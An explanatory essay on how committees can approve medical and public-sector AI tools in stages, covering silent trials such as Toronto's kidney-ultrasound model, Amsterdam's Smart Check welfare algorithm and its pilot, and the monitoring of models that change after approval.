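Hospitals can approve tools in stages even when those tools never reach an institutional review board (IRB). Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* announced that every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care must be registered with an oversight programme. The rule covers machine learning as well as formulas that doctors agreed on among themselves. According to Duke Health, the programme has checkpoints from design and development through testing and demonstration to deployment. The review *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes one phase as a silent evaluation.

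Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) reported in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* that Duke was managing 52 models under this system. Duke doesn't appear to have published how many models were held back or changed at the checkpoints. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the checkpoints stop bad models or nearly all models eventually pass. Even a yearly count of models held, changed and withdrawn at each checkpoint would help.

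UW Health, a health system in Wisconsin, requires a similar test of products it buys. Its committee evaluates a model partly by how well it performs on UW Health's own live data, according to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*. But the committee doesn't necessarily oversee AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify it and others have already measured its performance thoroughly. Skipping that review saves work but risks missing a device that performs worse on local patients.

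### How a silent trial works

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at a children's hospital in Toronto in which the model's output was hidden from doctors. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery for a blockage. On old images kept out of training, it had an AUC of 0.90.

The team first fixed the score at which the model would flag a kidney, aiming to catch 90% of blockages. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while separate researchers ran the model on each new ultrasound and recorded its prediction. The researchers later compared the predictions with the doctors' decisions about which children to operate on.

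The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The model had flagged all 523 kidneys, so it caught every blockage but was useless for deciding who needed surgery. The researchers first suspected that the new patients' ages or the side of the affected kidney explained the failure, but adjusting for these barely helped. The main cause was that the model had been trained on JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. When the team converted them, the AUC rose to 0.85.

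The researchers then added the new cases to the training data, retrained the model, and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys from later patients, where the AUC was 0.91 to 0.92. The second trial matters because a fix can work on the cases that revealed a problem but fail on others.

A committee reading the original application would have seen an accurate figure of 0.90 and had no reason to ask about file formats. Even a machine-learning expert might not have asked. But anyone could have understood the result of the first silent trial, because a model that flags every kidney can't help anyone choose between them.

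Recent examples show smaller losses:

- *From prediction to practice* (2026) tested a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Over 13 months and 5,882 appointments, its AUC was 0.61, down from 0.65 in earlier testing. The mix of appointments had changed, and staff were leaving the reason for a scan blank much less often. That blank had been the model's most useful clue.
- Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that finds side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system finds most real cases and raises few false alarms. It was 0.92 for current side effects in old notes. In three months of silent use on 884 new notes, it was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The later scores also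 covered the cause and certainty of each side effect, so the drop is only approximate.
- *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) found only a modest drop for a model that predicts deaths after surgery.

These cases may not be typical, since teams choose which trials to publish. Methods also vary widely. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (2026) found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. "We ran a silent trial" is therefore not a sufficient answer for a committee. It should at least ask how many patients had the condition, who determined the correct answers, and whether anyone treating the patients could see the output.

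A silent trial also raises an ethical question that lay members can help settle. If the hidden model predicts that a patient is in danger and the doctors seem not to have noticed, should the researchers alert the doctors? Doing so could save the patient, but it would let the model influence care, which a silent trial is meant to prevent. The committee should decide this before the trial starts.

### When staff can see the output

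A silent trial, by design, can't show how people will react to a model. Gallifant and colleagues studied this separately, in a randomised experiment in which 17 research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the AI's suggestions and some without. The suggestions cut the median time per note from about seven minutes to four. Staff graded all six possible side effects correctly in 25.9% of reviews with the suggestions, compared with 19.4% without them.

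Agreement between reviewers changed the most, rising from 0.22 to 0.85 for one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 for the other on a scale similar to kappa. But the share of individual severity grades that were correct rose only from 80% to 84%, which could be chance. People who see the same suggestion may agree because they all accept it, even when it is wrong. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate better consistency from complacency.

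A committee could ask the researchers to add some deliberately wrong suggestions to practice cases and count how often staff correct them. Members need no statistics to understand the result, and they would learn much more about human oversight from it than from an applicant's promise that a human will check every output.

*AI as an intervention* (2025) explains that a silent trial can measure how a model behaves in new conditions, but measuring its effect on patients requires other methods, such as a randomised trial. An accurate model can still fail to help patients if doctors ignore it or have no useful treatment to offer.

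### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried several of these steps on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications the city should investigate. Although no ethics committee ran the process, the city collected objections from welfare recipients, tested the model for bias and then piloted it. This allows a rare comparison of all three methods on one system.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city deliberately left out nationality and gender. Being flagged could be unpleasant even for honest applicants, because investigators could demand their bank statements and visit their homes.

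In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, it made three objections:

- Treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory.
- Using so much personal data to find a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate. (The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.)
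- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. Its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved it.

The city then ran the model on the previous year's applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports the original model's results on several measures of fairness.

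| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not needing investigation who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and to Dutch applicants by the last. Narrowing the gap on one measure can widen it on another when groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. That choice was a value judgment, and welfare recipients had a strong claim to take part in it.

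By the city's chosen measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. By contrast, the city found that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens and women.

To correct the model, the city changed the weight of past cases in the training data. For example, among applications that had deserved investigation, those from people with non-Western nationalities now counted for less. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did.

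### What the pilot showed

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. An employee still had to confirm that each flagged application deserved investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a difference the city had not looked for.

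The journalists and the city disagree about the model's accuracy. The journalists reported that it led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city said it seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The dispute is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no current results from the old process to compare it with.

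The extra investigations probably occurred because the city had set the score for flagging someone too low, which it could easily have fixed. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversed bias was harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it in a pilot of this size.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of meeting its condition on preventing unintended discrimination. Some of the team had wanted to test for about another year. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found biased.

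The welfare recipients' council had objected first, and consulting it cost the least. It persuaded the city to drop a questionable variable and asked whether the project was proportionate, a question no bias test could answer. But it couldn't have known which groups the model would wrongly flag, or how often. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported any version. If he was right, the council opposed using such models at all, and its opposition couldn't help the city choose between versions.

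The bias test measured a defect that nobody could have seen in the list of variables. The pilot then showed that the correction had failed on new applicants. Before the pilot, the city seems to have checked the corrected model only on older applications. Kwong and colleagues tested their corrected model on new patients while doctors still couldn't see its output. A similar second test in Amsterdam might have revealed the reversed bias before it affected anyone.

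We also think the city's condition was badly chosen. No test can show with certainty that a system doesn't discriminate, and the caseworkers would have failed the same condition. The city could instead have required the model to treat each group at least as fairly as the caseworkers did, and kept some caseworker screening during the pilot for comparison. The model might have failed that test too, but the city would have had a better reason for choosing between the model and the caseworkers.

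### Delay and routine approval

Testing in stages can delay good systems. The length of a silent trial depends mostly on how common the condition is. If 3% of patients develop sepsis and the model catches 60% of cases, a hospital needs about 100 cases, or 3,300 patients, to measure the 60% figure to within ten percentage points. That would take about 11 weeks at a hospital with 300 suitable patients a week but more than two years at one with 30, so small hospitals may have to pool their results.

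Fixing a problem can take longer than finding it. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026) found that a model performed worse at a second hospital. The researchers had to train it on six years of the second hospital's records to match its original performance, and they estimated that preparing those records would take 6,320 hours. Few hospitals could spend that much time on every tool.

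But silent trials can be faster than the alternatives. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, argue that conventional randomised trials are too slow and rigid for algorithms that keep changing. Some of the technical work can also be reused. *DEPLOYR* describes software at Stanford that ran 12 models silently in the hospital's records system. A committee can save more time by reserving the full sequence for systems that affect people's care or rights.

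Staged approval can also become a formality. By the time a system reaches the last stage, its developers have spent years on it and the committee has approved it twice, so refusing is harder. Amsterdam's decision to stop after four years is encouraging, but an elected official made it after a string of national scandals over similar systems. A hospital committee reviewing a colleague's model faces much less outside pressure. Writing the conditions for stopping into the first approval would help, because members would have to explain any decision to ignore them.

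### Who sets the pass mark

Developers who choose the condition for moving to the next stage can choose one they expect to meet. In Toronto, clinical experts agreed on the 90% target because missing a blockage would be especially harmful. A committee can help set such a target without understanding the model, since this means weighing missed cases against unnecessary tests or operations. It should do so before anyone has seen the results.

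The committee also has to say how many cases the trial must include. Suppose it requires a model to catch at least 80% of tumours in patients over 70, and the model's true rate is 70%. If the trial includes only ten such tumours, the model has a 38% chance of passing by luck. With 100 tumours, the chance is about 2%. A lay member is unlikely to calculate this, but she can ask a statistician how often a model that isn't good enough would pass.

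### Systems that change after approval

Eto and colleagues want teams to report any material change in a model's behaviour, training data or purpose, so the board can decide whether to review it again. Deciding what counts as material is difficult. A developer may consider a new prompt minor even though it changes how a chatbot answers patients.

Drawing on experience as an IRB reviewer at Emory University, Huang (2026), in *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, advises applicants to distinguish between a fixed model, one whose prompts or tools change, one that is retrained, and one that keeps learning during the study. In a sample answer, the team locks the model's version, its internal settings and the prompt before the analysis begins. Lay members can require the same locks and ask for a list of changes at each review.

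Locking a model permanently would also block improvements, so some proposals set limits within which it may change. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that tests each update against preset thresholds, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. The thresholds include a minimum level of performance and a fixed reference. If each version were compared only with the previous one, small losses could add up. A model that catches 90% of cases and may lose one percentage point per update could fall to 80% after ten updates that all passed. In a test on sepsis prediction, AEGIS sent one update for clinical review because performance had fallen below the fixed reference.

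How well hospitals do this is largely unknown. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of research on AI in use, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire their models.

### General-purpose models

A sepsis model has a single use, but staff can use a general-purpose language model for almost anything. A committee can't test every use, so it has to approve particular ones. Gallifant and colleagues' system runs on GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model, but its task is narrow enough to test because experts can read the same notes and agree on the right answers. Approval for that task would not show whether the same model is suitable for advising patients.

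Silent trials work less well for chatbots. Experts can judge a chatbot's unsent reply to a patient's message, but the patient's next message would depend on that reply, so a silent trial can't test a whole conversation. The nearest substitutes are conversations with volunteers or actors, followed by a small pilot in which a clinician reads each reply before the patient does. Huang recommends expert review when participants talk directly to a generative AI that has no fixed script.

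People may also start using an approved tool for something else. A committee can enforce Eto and colleagues' written boundaries only if someone checks how people use the system. For a tool approved only to summarise notes, a reviewer could read a random sample of staff requests each month and count how many were for a diagnosis.
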